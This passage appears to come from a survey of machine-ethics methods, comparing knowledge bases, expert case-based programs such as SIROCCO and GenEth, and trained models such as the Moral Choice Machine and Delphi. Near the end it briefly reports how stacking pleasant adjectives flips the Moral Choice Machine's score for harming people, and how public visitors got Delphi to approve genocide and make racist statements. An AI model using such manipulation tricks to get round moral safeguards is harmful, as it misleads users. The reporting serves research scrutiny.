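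CANDLE's ranking is meant to favour interesting statements by averaging four scores: how many sentences a group contains, how few similar sentences there are about other countries, how large a share of the summary consists of nouns, and how clearly the sentences concern the topic. This lowers the rank of empty statements such as "Chinese food is good". But it would also lower the rank of the most important moral norms, because a rule against stealing does not distinguish one country from another. CANDLE also has no category for morality. Its categories are food, drinks, clothing, rituals, and either traditions or behaviours. It can help a program avoid giving offence at a funeral, but it was not designed to supply basic moral rules such as the one against stealing.

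Crowd workers rated 100 random statements about five well-known countries for plausibility, from 0 to 2. CANDLE's summaries scored 1.50 and the original sentences 1.21, while Quasimodo's statements about the same countries scored 0.68. At least one worker found 1% of CANDLE's statements offensive, compared with 13% and 18% for Quasimodo and another earlier collection. In a separate test covering all 196 countries, CANDLE scored 1.25 for plausibility. The two samples differ in other ways, but the lower score suggests that the method works less well for countries that English web pages seldom discuss.

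These checks covered a few hundred statements out of about 60,000 groups. Advocates of collecting norms in advance are right that people can inspect the resulting store, but that doesn't mean anyone has. One person could feasibly read CANDLE's 60,000 summaries, which would take about 167 hours at ten seconds each. At the same rate, Quasimodo's 2.3 million triples would take nearly 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

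Nguyen and colleagues compute an embedding of each new question and retrieve the two statements closest to it. They tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes about culture. GPT-3 answered 77.0% correctly by itself and 81.4% with the retrieved statements, a gain of 22 questions. It scored 75.4% when given statements that GPT-3 had generated earlier. Newer models have overtaken GPT-3 and may gain less from retrieved statements.

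Unlike an exact lookup in ConceptNet, which can come back empty, this search always returns the two nearest statements, even if neither is relevant to the question. A program could return nothing when the nearest statement is too far away, but somebody would have to choose the cutoff, and a poor choice would either leave questions unanswered or let irrelevant matches through.

### Rules of thumb written on request

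The collections described so far mostly record what people do. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected judgements directly. It took 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources: 32,000 from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 from another where people ask whether they have behaved badly, 30,000 from a set of short everyday stories, and 12,000 from the headlines of the advice column *Dear Abby*.

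Paid workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb about it, as if explaining acceptable behaviour to a five-year-old. Every rule had to state an action and a judgement of it, and make sense without the situation. The rules also couldn't be too specific or too vague. "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" is too specific to be useful in other situations. If the situation is that somebody doesn't tip a cashier, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and the guidelines instead recommend a rule that it is usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops.

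The result was 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique. "Punching a friend who stole from me" has four:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The collection keeps these considerations separate, whereas a program that counts good and bad outcomes would add them together. A reader can see that two concern the narrator and two the friend. The last rule doesn't conflict with the first, since it permits wanting revenge but not taking it. But the collection does not rank the rules, so a program that must produce a verdict still has to determine which one matters most.

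Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them. In total there are 12 kinds of label, of which these are the main ones:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | morality, social norm, advice, or a plain statement of how things are |
| Moral foundation | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity |
| Judgement of the action | five steps from very bad to very good |
| Share of people who would agree | under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, over 90% |
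| Legality | illegal, tolerated or dependent on circumstances, legal |
| Cultural pressure | five steps from strongly against to strongly for |
| Control | something a person does, or something that happens to a person |
| Person | whom the rule is for, and whether that person actually does the act |

Social Chemistry's labels address some of the objections to the Hokkaido lexicon, which adds up hits for the law and hits for public approval as if they measured the same thing. In Social Chemistry, an act can be legal, bad and subject to no cultural pressure. The workers also had to record a rule's original judgement even when they disagreed with it, but they could express doubt by lowering their estimate of the share of people who would agree.

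That share, however, is each worker's guess. The researchers had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see how much the labels depended on who was answering. Women, people in cities and people with more education tended to think that more people would agree with a rule. The differences were small but statistically significant.

Forbes and colleagues checked their workers more thoroughly than most such projects do. Applicants took a paid test with a quiz on the guidelines. Those who passed could work on a few situations while the researchers read every rule they wrote, and after that each batch was spot-checked. Only 137 people took part, so even if all of them wrote rules, they wrote more than 2,100 each on average. Of them, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues limit their study to the English-speaking cultures of North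 America, since social norms differ between cultures. The Hokkaido group wanted machines to imitate millions of people instead of a few, and by that standard a panel of 137 is a step back, even if its members were careful.

The situations are also very short and seldom mention where something happens or who the people are, although both can change the judgement. Forbes and colleagues themselves point out that calling the police on one's neighbours may be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling.

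One of their tests measured how well such a collection works as a reference. They gave a program about 83,000 of the situations and tested it on others from the collection. For each new situation, the program found the most similar stored one and returned one of its rules. Human raters gave these rules an average relevance of 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random and 2.78 for rules written by the best language model the researchers had trained on the same collection. Even with 83,000 situations to choose from, the closest match was often not similar enough for its rule to fit the new situation well. The collection has since had more influence as training data than as something to search, and the Allen Institute for AI used it in training Delphi.

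### A graph of everyday values

De Giorgis and Gangemi (2023), in *That's All Folks*, collected values rather than rules of thumb about acts. These values include punctuality, fitness and wealth, which the main psychological theories leave out. They took more than 350 candidates from lists on the web, merged near-duplicates such as "winning" and "victory", and kept more than 300. They then connected each value to words and concepts that suggest it. For "risk", they searched existing language databases for related kinds of situation, chose the suitable ones by hand, and added the verbs that describe them, such as "gamble" and "venture". The result is a knowledge graph, a network in which each link represents how two things are related.

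A program called FRED turns each new sentence into a small graph. A second program looks up every element of this graph and attaches any value linked to it. If no element has a linked value, the sentence gets no value.

This seldom happened in the test, which used 1,000 annotations of Reddit sentences by people who had looked for moral values. FRED could process 944 of them, and the program found at least one everyday value in 855. De Giorgis and Gangemi regard this as a significant gain, because the annotators had found a specific moral value in only 228. But the program found an everyday value in 220 of those 228 cases (96%) and in 635 of the other 716 (89%), where the annotators had found no moral value or only a vague moral tone. Since the program finds values in nearly all sentences, their presence is little evidence that a sentence has moral content. The comparison isn't entirely fair,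 since many of the values in the graph, such as intelligence, are not moral ones.

One sentence in the test condemned the theft of a politician's data to "change the course" of an election. The program correctly connected "dangerous" with risk, but it also connected "course" with learning, as if it meant a course of study. De Giorgis and Gangemi could trace this error to a single wrong link between a word and its meaning, which is an advantage of a structured store. But the program made the error when reading the new sentence, so correcting the stored graph in advance would not have prevented it.

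The graph alone is also not enough to reach a verdict. It may show that a sentence involves both loyalty and betrayal, as it did here, without showing which side the writer is on or whether the writer is right.

### Statements written by a language model

A language model can now fill a knowledge base much faster than volunteers can. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on topics including food, weddings, child-rearing and death. They object that earlier collections, including CANDLE's successors, store isolated facts and leave out the order in which people do things.

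Each statement has one of five relations, which cover what a person needs to do beforehand, what that person or others will want to do next, and how the act affects that person or others. For example, "If x insults someone, others will feel angry" describes an effect on others. The relation specifies who is affected, which is useful for moral judgement. The 2010 Hokkaido program lacked this information, so when it found joy after "deceiving somebody", it could not determine whether the deceiver or the victim was happy.

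GPT-4o first wrote statements for 65 subtopics. In three further rounds, it filled in the steps between two actions and added what might come afterwards. When a new action was very similar to a stored one, the program reused the stored one, joining the statements into longer sequences. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 37,000 statements in English and 17,000 in the other languages.

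Two native speakers for each country then checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of positive answers.

| Country and language | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 89.9 |
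| Japan, English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 73.9 |

Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge best in English. Its English output was more correct in all four countries where they could compare languages, but it was more coherent in only two and less coherent in the other two. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better in both respects.

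The evaluators counted a statement as correct if both parts were valid actions and the relation between them was right. They did not judge whether most people in the country behave that way or approve of it, so a correct statement could still be a stereotype. The evaluators flagged few of the items they reviewed, but Tonga and colleagues did not study stereotypes systematically, and they warn against treating the collection as a finished dataset.

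The argument for inspection is also weaker when a language model generates the statements, because a reader can see what a statement claims but not what it is based on. Nguyen and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, noting that nobody can trace a language model's statement back to a particular source. A reader who doubts a CANDLE summary can look at the sentences it is based on, whereas checking a GPT-4o statement requires already knowing the answer or asking somebody who does.

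As in CANDLE, an embedding search finds the stored entries closest to a new question. Tonga and colleagues gave these entries to twelve smaller language models answering multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. For the Indonesian questions, the best version of the store raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average. For the Arab questions, the best version raised it by 0.4 points, and the other three lowered it. Results varied widely between models. With statements in Arabic, one model rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while another fell from 49.3% to 37.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

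The choice of countries may be part of the problem. The Arab questions cover 13 countries, but Egypt is the only one of them in the store. A question about a wedding in another Arab country would bring up Egyptian customs, because those are the nearest entries.

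## The case for expert examples matched by structure

*Social Chemistry 101* offers four rules of thumb about punching a friend who stole something, but it doesn't show which matters most. A professional ethics board has to settle that kind of question whenever it decides a case, and it publishes its reasons. Advocates of case-based reasoning expect a few dozen well-analysed cases to guide a program better than millions of blog posts, because experts have already marked the facts that determined each decision.

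Rzepka and Araki point out that most people behave decently without studying ethics. But in *Machine Ethics* (2007), Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, stress that making ethical decisions every day does not make someone an expert. Both observations can be true. People don't need to consult a board to know that stealing is wrong, but many decent people would be unsure what to do when a duty to a client conflicts with a duty to the public.

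Experts could also write down general principles for a program to apply. Bruce McLaren, who built two case-based programs at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* that this is hard because such principles are too abstract for formal deduction and philosophers have never agreed on one theory to take them from.

### A case as a sequence of events

McLaren's program SIROCCO uses cases decided by the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board applies a code with 74 provisions, most of which are very general and some of which conflict. In a paper in *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (1999), edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, McLaren and Kevin Ashley explain how the program stores these cases.

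In Case 92-6, Technician A takes samples from drums on a client's property and suspects that they contain hazardous waste. His supervisor, Engineer B, tells him only to document the samples. Because the client gives the firm other business, Engineer B tells the client only about "questionable material" and suggests removing it, without passing on the technician's suspicion. The board decided that the duty to the public overrode the duty to the client, and that Engineer B should have reported the possible hazard to the client or the authorities.

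To store the case, somebody rewrites it as a numbered list of facts, each with a note on when it happened. Case 92-6 takes 14 facts, including these six:

| No. | Fact | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technician A collects samples from the client's site | while the firm works for the client |
| 6 | Technician A believes the samples may be hazardous | after 5 |
| 9 | Technician A tells Engineer B so | after 6 |
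| 10 | Engineer B has Technician A record that the samples exist | after 9 |
| 11 | Engineer B gives the client limited information about the site | after 10 |
| 12 | Engineer B does not tell the client what the technician believes | as part of 11 |

The writer must use a fixed vocabulary of 70 types of actor and object, 190 "fact primitives" such as "is employed by", and 11 time relations. The writer also marks the facts whose ethics are in question, facts 11 and 12 in this example, and lists the provisions and earlier cases that the board cited.

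The order of events can change the judgement. If Engineer B had spoken to the client before the technician raised his suspicion, Engineer B would have had nothing to conceal. The Hokkaido programs do not reconstruct who knew what at each point.

The encoding also loses information. Even if the board marked what mattered, the program has only what the person who encoded the case kept. None of the 14 facts mentions the client's other business with the firm, which was Engineer B's reason for saying so little. In the original text, the technician knows that the firm must notify the authorities if the material is hazardous. The encoded version drops this condition, so he simply knows that the authorities should hear of a hazard or potential hazard.

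### A fast pass and a slow pass

Comparing the full structure of two cases is slow. The 14 facts of Case 92-6 can be paired one to one with 14 facts of another case in 14! (about 87 billion) ways. McLaren and Ashley therefore borrowed a two-stage design from research on analogy.

1. The fast pass ignores order and roles. It compares which fact primitives the new case and each stored case contain, and keeps the stored cases that overlap most.
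2. The slow pass takes only these candidates and tries to align their facts with those of the new case, so that each person plays a consistent role and the events happen in a compatible order.

Suppose Engineer B had been suspicious of the drums and told Technician A, who then kept the suspicion from the client. The fast pass would find the same primitives as in Case 92-6. The slow pass could distinguish the two cases because the subordinate is now the one concealing the danger.

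Two real NSPE cases show why shared words are a poor guide. In one, Attorney X asks Engineer A, a forensic expert, to investigate an explosion on behalf of a boiler manufacturer. Engineer A chairs a standards committee and learns that the other side's expert sits on one of its subcommittees. In the other, Engineer A gives Attorney X a report, then discovers before the settlement negotiations end that his data were wrong and that better data would have changed his conclusions.

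Both cases involve an Engineer A, an Attorney X and forensic work for a lawsuit, and both end with the question "What are Engineer A's ethical obligations under the circumstances?" A program that compared words would rate them as similar. But the boiler case raises the issue of conflicts of interest, because of a relationship that existed before anyone hired Engineer A, while the other raises the issue of honesty in professional reports, because of an error that came to light after he had submitted his work. The provisions that help with one may therefore be useless for the other.

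A weakness of matching by structure is that two people may encode the same event differently. One might write that an engineer "is employed by" a firm, and another that he accepted an offer of employment from it. GREBE, an earlier legal program, had this problem. McLaren and Ashley tried to prevent it with a website that offered definitions, a tutorial and 47 encoded cases as models, and by making the retrieval tolerate small variations.

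### What SIROCCO returns

SIROCCO returns provisions of the code and past cases that may be relevant, for an engineer or student to use in their own analysis. It does not give a verdict. For a new case about an engineer who plays down a danger to please a client, it might return Case 92-6 and the provisions on public safety and on duties to clients.

The program can connect such general provisions with particular facts because the board has already done so. McLaren calls this an extensional definition, which explains a term through its instances. "Protect the public" is vague, but its meaning becomes clearer each time the board applies it to a case. The board's opinions also show how it resolved conflicts between provisions, such as when it put public safety above the client's interests.

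*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) tested whether these links helped by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked them and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. The complete version predicted relevant provisions and cases better than either. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (McLaren and Ashley) had earlier reported the same kind of advantage over competing methods.

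The comparison with the stripped-down version is more informative because it changes only one thing. It is good evidence that an expert's explanation contains usable information beyond the facts of the case. However, SIROCCO was judged against what the board itself had found relevant, so a program that learns the board's habits will do well even if the board regularly overlooks something. Since SIROCCO gives no verdicts, its results also can't be compared with the accuracy figures of the Hokkaido programs.

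### Comparing reasons

Truth-Teller, McLaren's earlier program, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) illustrates it with two cases that share hardly any words. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit.

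Each case enters the program with a list of possible actions and the reasons for them, so the program doesn't have to find the reasons itself. It sorts them under four general headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The first of its four phases, alignment, matches reasons under the same heading.

| | Victor | Terry | Shared heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| For telling the truth | the client's right to know of his inexperience | enforcing the rules for the other teams | fairness |
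| For keeping silent | money and professional status | a competitive advantage for the team | producing benefit |

The second phase, qualification, estimates how strong each reason is. A reason counts as stronger than another if more serious consequences depend on it, or if it ranks higher on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and being based on a principle) and lower on none. A client depends on his lawyer more than rival teams depend on Terry, so fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case.

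As printed, this rule can make two reasons each stronger than the other. If they are equal except that one has graver consequences and the other involves more trust, the first is stronger by the test of consequences and the second by the test of trust. The program would need another rule to decide such conflicts, which are the cases where people most want help.

The program selects the points worth mentioning in the third phase and writes them up in the fourth. For Victor and Terry, it gives arguments on both sides. Victor owes his client more, but Terry would be setting an example of honesty for children, his reasons for telling the truth are all unselfish, and the advantage he would lose is probably small.

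The program can also detect when a comparison is of little use. It compared Victor with Josh, who has been asked by a wanted murderer for the address of the murderer's next intended victim. Both men must decide whether to reveal something, but a life depends on Josh's answer, so the program reported that the dilemmas were difficult to compare and gave no argument about which man had the better reason to tell the truth. Counting good and bad outcomes would not produce this warning.

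Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 comparisons by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 comparisons by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 comparisons of Victor with other cases, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two human texts scored very differently. The better one received 9, 8.8 and 8.8, so from the averages the other must have received about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than this weaker one on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley are careful not to make much of this. They had only two human texts, which covered different pairs of cases from those the program compared. Also, one of the graders was Carson Strong, the medical ethicist whose method of comparing cases the program was meant to support.

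The ethicists' objections are at least as useful as their grades. Several complained that the program's analysis never covered what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Some questioned its more abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain alike as "producing benefit". Almost any two dilemmas will share a reason if the headings are general enough, as with the broad outcome categories in the Hokkaido lexicons.

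### Turning cases into a principle

McLaren's programs keep the cases and consult them each time, while the Andersons want to extract a general principle from them. The Andersons start from prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them, so they need a way to decide which duty is stronger. Their Philosophy Now article, *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, describes a solution inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which is to generalise from intuitions about particular cases and then test the result on further cases.

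According to their project website, Machine Ethics, the Andersons find cases on which there is general agreement, identify the duties involved, derive a principle that balances those duties, and build it into a machine. Their program GenEth does this in a dialogue with ethicists.

In an invented example, a robot reminds patients to take their medicine, and a patient refuses. The robot can either tell the doctor or accept the refusal. The ethicists score how well each option fulfils each duty. For each duty, the program then subtracts the score for accepting the refusal from the score for telling the doctor.

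| What the patient refuses | Preventing harm | Respecting the patient's choice | Ethicists' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| a vital drug | +3 | −2 | tell the doctor |
| a vitamin pill | +1 | −2 | accept the refusal |
| another vital drug, while confused | +3 | −1 | none yet |

The program looks for a rule that covers the first case and excludes the second, such as "tell the doctor if the difference for preventing harm is at least 3 and the difference for respecting choice is at least −2". This rule also settles the third case, which nobody has judged. But a minimum of 2 for preventing harm would fit the first two judgements equally well, so the program needs another case to choose between the two minimums. An ethicist who reads the rule can see this gap, which would be much harder to find in a collection of separate cases.

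The Andersons think no list of cases could cover everything a machine might do, so they want a rule. They would also let machines decide only where ethicists agree. They expect this to be less restrictive than it sounds, because people are more likely to agree on how a machine should treat them than on how they should treat each other. Still, their working systems have been narrow. An earlier program, about patients who refuse treatment, covered only about 16 possible cases.

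Marcello Guarini trained his neural network on judgements about cases of killing and letting die, without giving it a principle. The website CogSci Summaries describes this as an attempt to settle a philosophical debate over whether moral reasoning rests on principles or on cases. If such a network labels new cases correctly, then a system can sort cases without being given a principle. But a principle may still be involved, because the network's weights may amount to a rule that nobody has written down.

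### What expert cases cost

By 1999 the NSPE board had analysed more than 400 cases, but McLaren and Ashley had encoded only 64. They admit that transcribing a new case is "by no means easy or quick". Even at one hour per case, encoding the remaining 340 or so would take one person more than eight working weeks, whereas nobody had to encode the entries in the Hokkaido group's blog corpus.

The 64 encoded cases were fewer than the code's 74 provisions. Each case may involve several provisions, but some provisions will still have had few examples or none. A fixed vocabulary also becomes dated. The board has since decided a case about engineers' use of artificial intelligence, for which the 1999 vocabulary probably has no suitable terms.

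Coverage outside the professions is a bigger problem. No board has decades of rulings on which apples a household robot may throw away or when it may wake a baby. The method suits a hospital or an engineering firm, where difficult cases recur and somebody has the authority to decide them. For everyday life, a designer would first have to choose the experts, and that choice would influence many later results. The NSPE board applies a profession's own code to its members, and people living near a hazardous site might rank the code's provisions differently.

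### Precedents for language models

Language models can reduce the work of encoding cases. *ProEthica* (2026) presents a system in which a model reads the text of a case and extracts nine types of component: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. People review the vocabulary it builds. In a test, searching by these components found more of the precedents that expert boards had cited than comparing text embeddings did. This result supports matching by structure, and embeddings are a much stronger baseline than the full-text search of 2003. As in McLaren's test, though, the standard was the boards' own citations.

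*Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to military medicine, where medics must decide whom to treat first. The system takes professional guidelines as the norm and uses similar past decisions to identify justified departures from them. This gives precedents a clear function, which exceptions did not have in the Hokkaido crawler.

Others want to use cases to guide general-purpose language models. Companies commonly train these models on people's ratings of their answers, or on a written list of principles called a constitution. *Case Repositories* (2023), a project funded by an OpenAI grant programme, proposes adding a store of precedents to the constitution. Experts identify the features that matter in a field, a language model writes variations of some initial cases, and members of the public judge them. The store combines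 expert and popular judgement, whereas SIROCCO relied on a single board. The project describes itself as an early attempt, and it offers a way to build the store but no evidence that a model behaves better with one.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the fullest argument for this approach, drawing on the common law and on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. People can often agree about a particular case even when they disagree on principles. A model guided by such agreements would depend less on principles chosen by a company or on the views of a majority. The article's author has since begun working with researchers developing the method, and describes the method's main benefit, more specific guidance, as theoretical.

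Agreement on cases may not extend as far as this argument requires. Two people can agree that Victor should tell his client the truth, one because the client has a right to know and the other because honesty will bring Victor more business. If the client is about to leave the country for good, the second reason no longer applies, and the two may disagree. A model cannot predict this from a precedent that records only their shared verdict. Recording their reasons too would help, but then they would have to negotiate over the reasons as well.

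## The case for trained models, with and without retrieved examples

A program can look up an engineering board's published rulings, but there are no such rulings on everyday questions such as whether to kill time or what to sing at a graduation. A language model learns a good deal about what people do and how others react by predicting words in a huge amount of text, so advocates of trained models think a program may not need to search for that knowledge each time it gets a query.

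Rzepka partly concedes this in his 2022 grant report. He had collected text in several languages to compare cultures, and he writes that researchers can now make such comparisons by prompting multilingual models. He also thinks these models have made it harder to see what a machine's answers are based on.

A trained model may contain a lot of moral knowledge and still answer better if a program first shows it similar cases. Evidence of that knowledge therefore does not show that retrieval has become useless.

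### Should I kill time?

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, tried to get moral judgements out of a model that nobody had trained to make them. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. To judge an act such as killing time, their program works as follows:

1. It puts the act into a question, "Should I kill time?"
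2. It computes embeddings of the question and of two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not".
3. It measures how similar each answer is to the question and subtracts one similarity from the other:

   score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

4. It repeats this with nine other questions, such as "Is it okay to kill time?" and "Is it polite to kill time?", and averages the ten scores.

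If, hypothetically, the similarities were 0.42 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", the score for that question would be +0.02. The method assumes that a fitting answer is more similar to its question than an unfitting one. It needs several questions because an act can be okay without being polite or recommended.

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| greet my friend | +0.036 |
| kill time | +0.009 |
| torture prisoners | +0.003 |
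| eat bread | −0.041 |
| be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| kill people | −0.047 |
| eat meat | −0.049 |
| pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| eat animal products | −0.061 |

The program separates killing time from killing people, which a list of forbidden verbs can't do. It also ranks the variants of "kill" sensibly, with killing time as the least bad, followed by killing a killer, killing mosquitoes and killing people. Its ranking across different acts makes much less sense. For example, it rates eating animal products as worse than killing people, and Schramowski and colleagues themselves call such rankings questionable. A household robot would need a limit that works for all acts, but the boundary they observed between good and bad verbs, at about −0.02, would forbid eating bread and allow torturing prisoners.

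Their main numerical result is a correlation of 0.73 between the program's scores for 100 verbs and the same verbs' associations in a separate word embedding. They chose the 50 verbs that this embedding placed closest to pleasant words such as "joy" and the 50 it placed closest to unpleasant words such as "murder". The correlation therefore shows that two embeddings agree, not that the program agrees with people. Leaving out the verbs in between also tends to make a correlation look stronger. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues replaced the encoder with a newer one, Sentence-BERT, and the correlation on the same kind of comparison rose to 0.88.

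The 2020 paper also describes how to fool the program by adding pleasant adjectives.

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| harm people | −0.058 |
| harm good people | −0.035 |
| harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | +0.019 |

A search of Japanese blogs for the last phrase would almost certainly find nothing, so the Hokkaido program would give no verdict. The Moral Choice Machine always gives a score, which is its great advantage for rare acts such as killing a president, but the score doesn't show how much text it is based on. After Schramowski and colleagues retrained the encoder on religious books and national constitutions, "travel to Germany" had the second-highest score of all the acts, although those texts never mention travelling and Germany within two consecutive sentences.

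They also retrained it on news and old books, hoping to track moral change over time. "Kill time" ranked 76th among the acts in news from 1996–97 and first in news from 2008–09. Public opinion about idleness is unlikely to have changed that much in twelve years, so the score probably depends on other features of the text.

### A direction in the embedding space

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, dropped the yes and no answers. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions, computed the embeddings with Sentence-BERT, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these embeddings differ most. If **u** is the embedding of a new phrase and **m** is this direction, with a length of 1, the score is

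score = **u** · **m**

which measures how far the phrase lies along the direction. They then divided every score by the size of the most extreme one, for killing people, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.

Twenty-nine students and 234 online workers answered yes or no to 117 questions about acts. The scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. In the table, 1 means that everybody approved of the act and −1 means that nobody did.

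| Act | Model | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The model can make serious mistakes despite a correlation of nearly 0.8. It gave eating meat −0.6, the same score as stealing, though about 90% of the online workers approved of eating meat. Only half of the students did, so how closely the model matches human judgment also depends a lot on which people the researchers ask.

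The direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among the verbs the researchers chose. With random verbs it accounted for about 15%, and the scores had only a moderate correlation with people's answers or none. The researchers therefore had to choose suitable verbs to bring out the moral knowledge in the model. Choosing them is far less work than compiling a consequence lexicon, but the resulting small word list still reflects somebody's idea of good and bad acts.

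The model also did fairly well on 966 pairs of sentences in which a small change reverses the judgement, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. It scored the better sentence higher in 84.16% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and it had not been trained on any of them. Choosing between two similar sentences is easier than judging one alone, because it needs no cutoff between good and bad. The researchers also used the scores to filter the words that another model, GPT-2, was about to write. With the filter, the share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. The researchers warn against using the scores as moral advice.

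### How Delphi learned from judgements

The Allen Institute for AI trained its model Delphi directly on moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 that had been trained further on common-sense questions. It has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used UNICORN because judging an act often requires knowing what it will do. For example, a model can't tell that a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned something about electricity. They then trained UNICORN on a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank.

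| Source | Judgements |
|---|---|
| *Social Chemistry 101*, everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories, short narratives | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames, statements about social groups | 28,000 |
| ETHICS, clear-cut moral situations | 21,000 |

Templates turned all of these into questions and answers. Nearly nine tenths of the 1.7 million judgements come from *Social Chemistry 101*, which has 292,000 rules written by 137 workers, so there are about five training examples for each of its rules. The judgements therefore represent far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions, from even fewer people.

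Delphi answers with yes, no or a short phrase. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It called throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. Delphi shows the sensitivity to micro-context that Rzepka and Araki wanted without searching for anything.

On examples from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training, Delphi's answers matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time.

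| Model | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training isn't enough and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The comparison doesn't fully support this. Delphi was trained on judgements from the same sources as the test questions, formatted with the same templates. GPT-4 was given no examples showing, for instance, where these workers draw the line between "okay" and "good". GPT-3 gained 22.6 points from examples in its prompt. It is unlikely to have learned that much about morality from a prompt, so some of the gain probably came from learning which kind of answer counted as correct.

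Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700 judgements. Adding the remaining judgements, almost 1.7 million, raised this by 6.3 points to 93.2%. Most of what Delphi needed must already have been in UNICORN. This is good evidence that training on text supplies common sense, and weaker evidence that a model needs a very large set of moral judgements.

The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on plain acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixed set one seventh the size, which also included acts with circumstances, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixed set scored 89.7%, and the other scored 87.1%.

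### Delphi in public

The institute put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. It had received over four million queries by the time a later version of the preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), appeared. At the test's error rate of 7.2%, Delphi would have given almost 290,000 wrong answers. The true rate may well have been higher, because many visitors were trying to make it fail.

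The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, by philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, collects some of Delphi's results. Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. It also called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Visitors got it to make racist and sexist statements and to approve of genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept terms and conditions.

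Delphi's mistake about violently mashing potatoes is another example of the "killing time" problem. Delphi had learned to tell a ball from a meatball, but it still gave more weight to "violently" than to the harmless object. A search for what happens after people mash potatoes would probably have found that they eat dinner. Allen and Karlan explain such errors by saying that Delphi's answers are a statistical blend of opinions about similarly worded situations.

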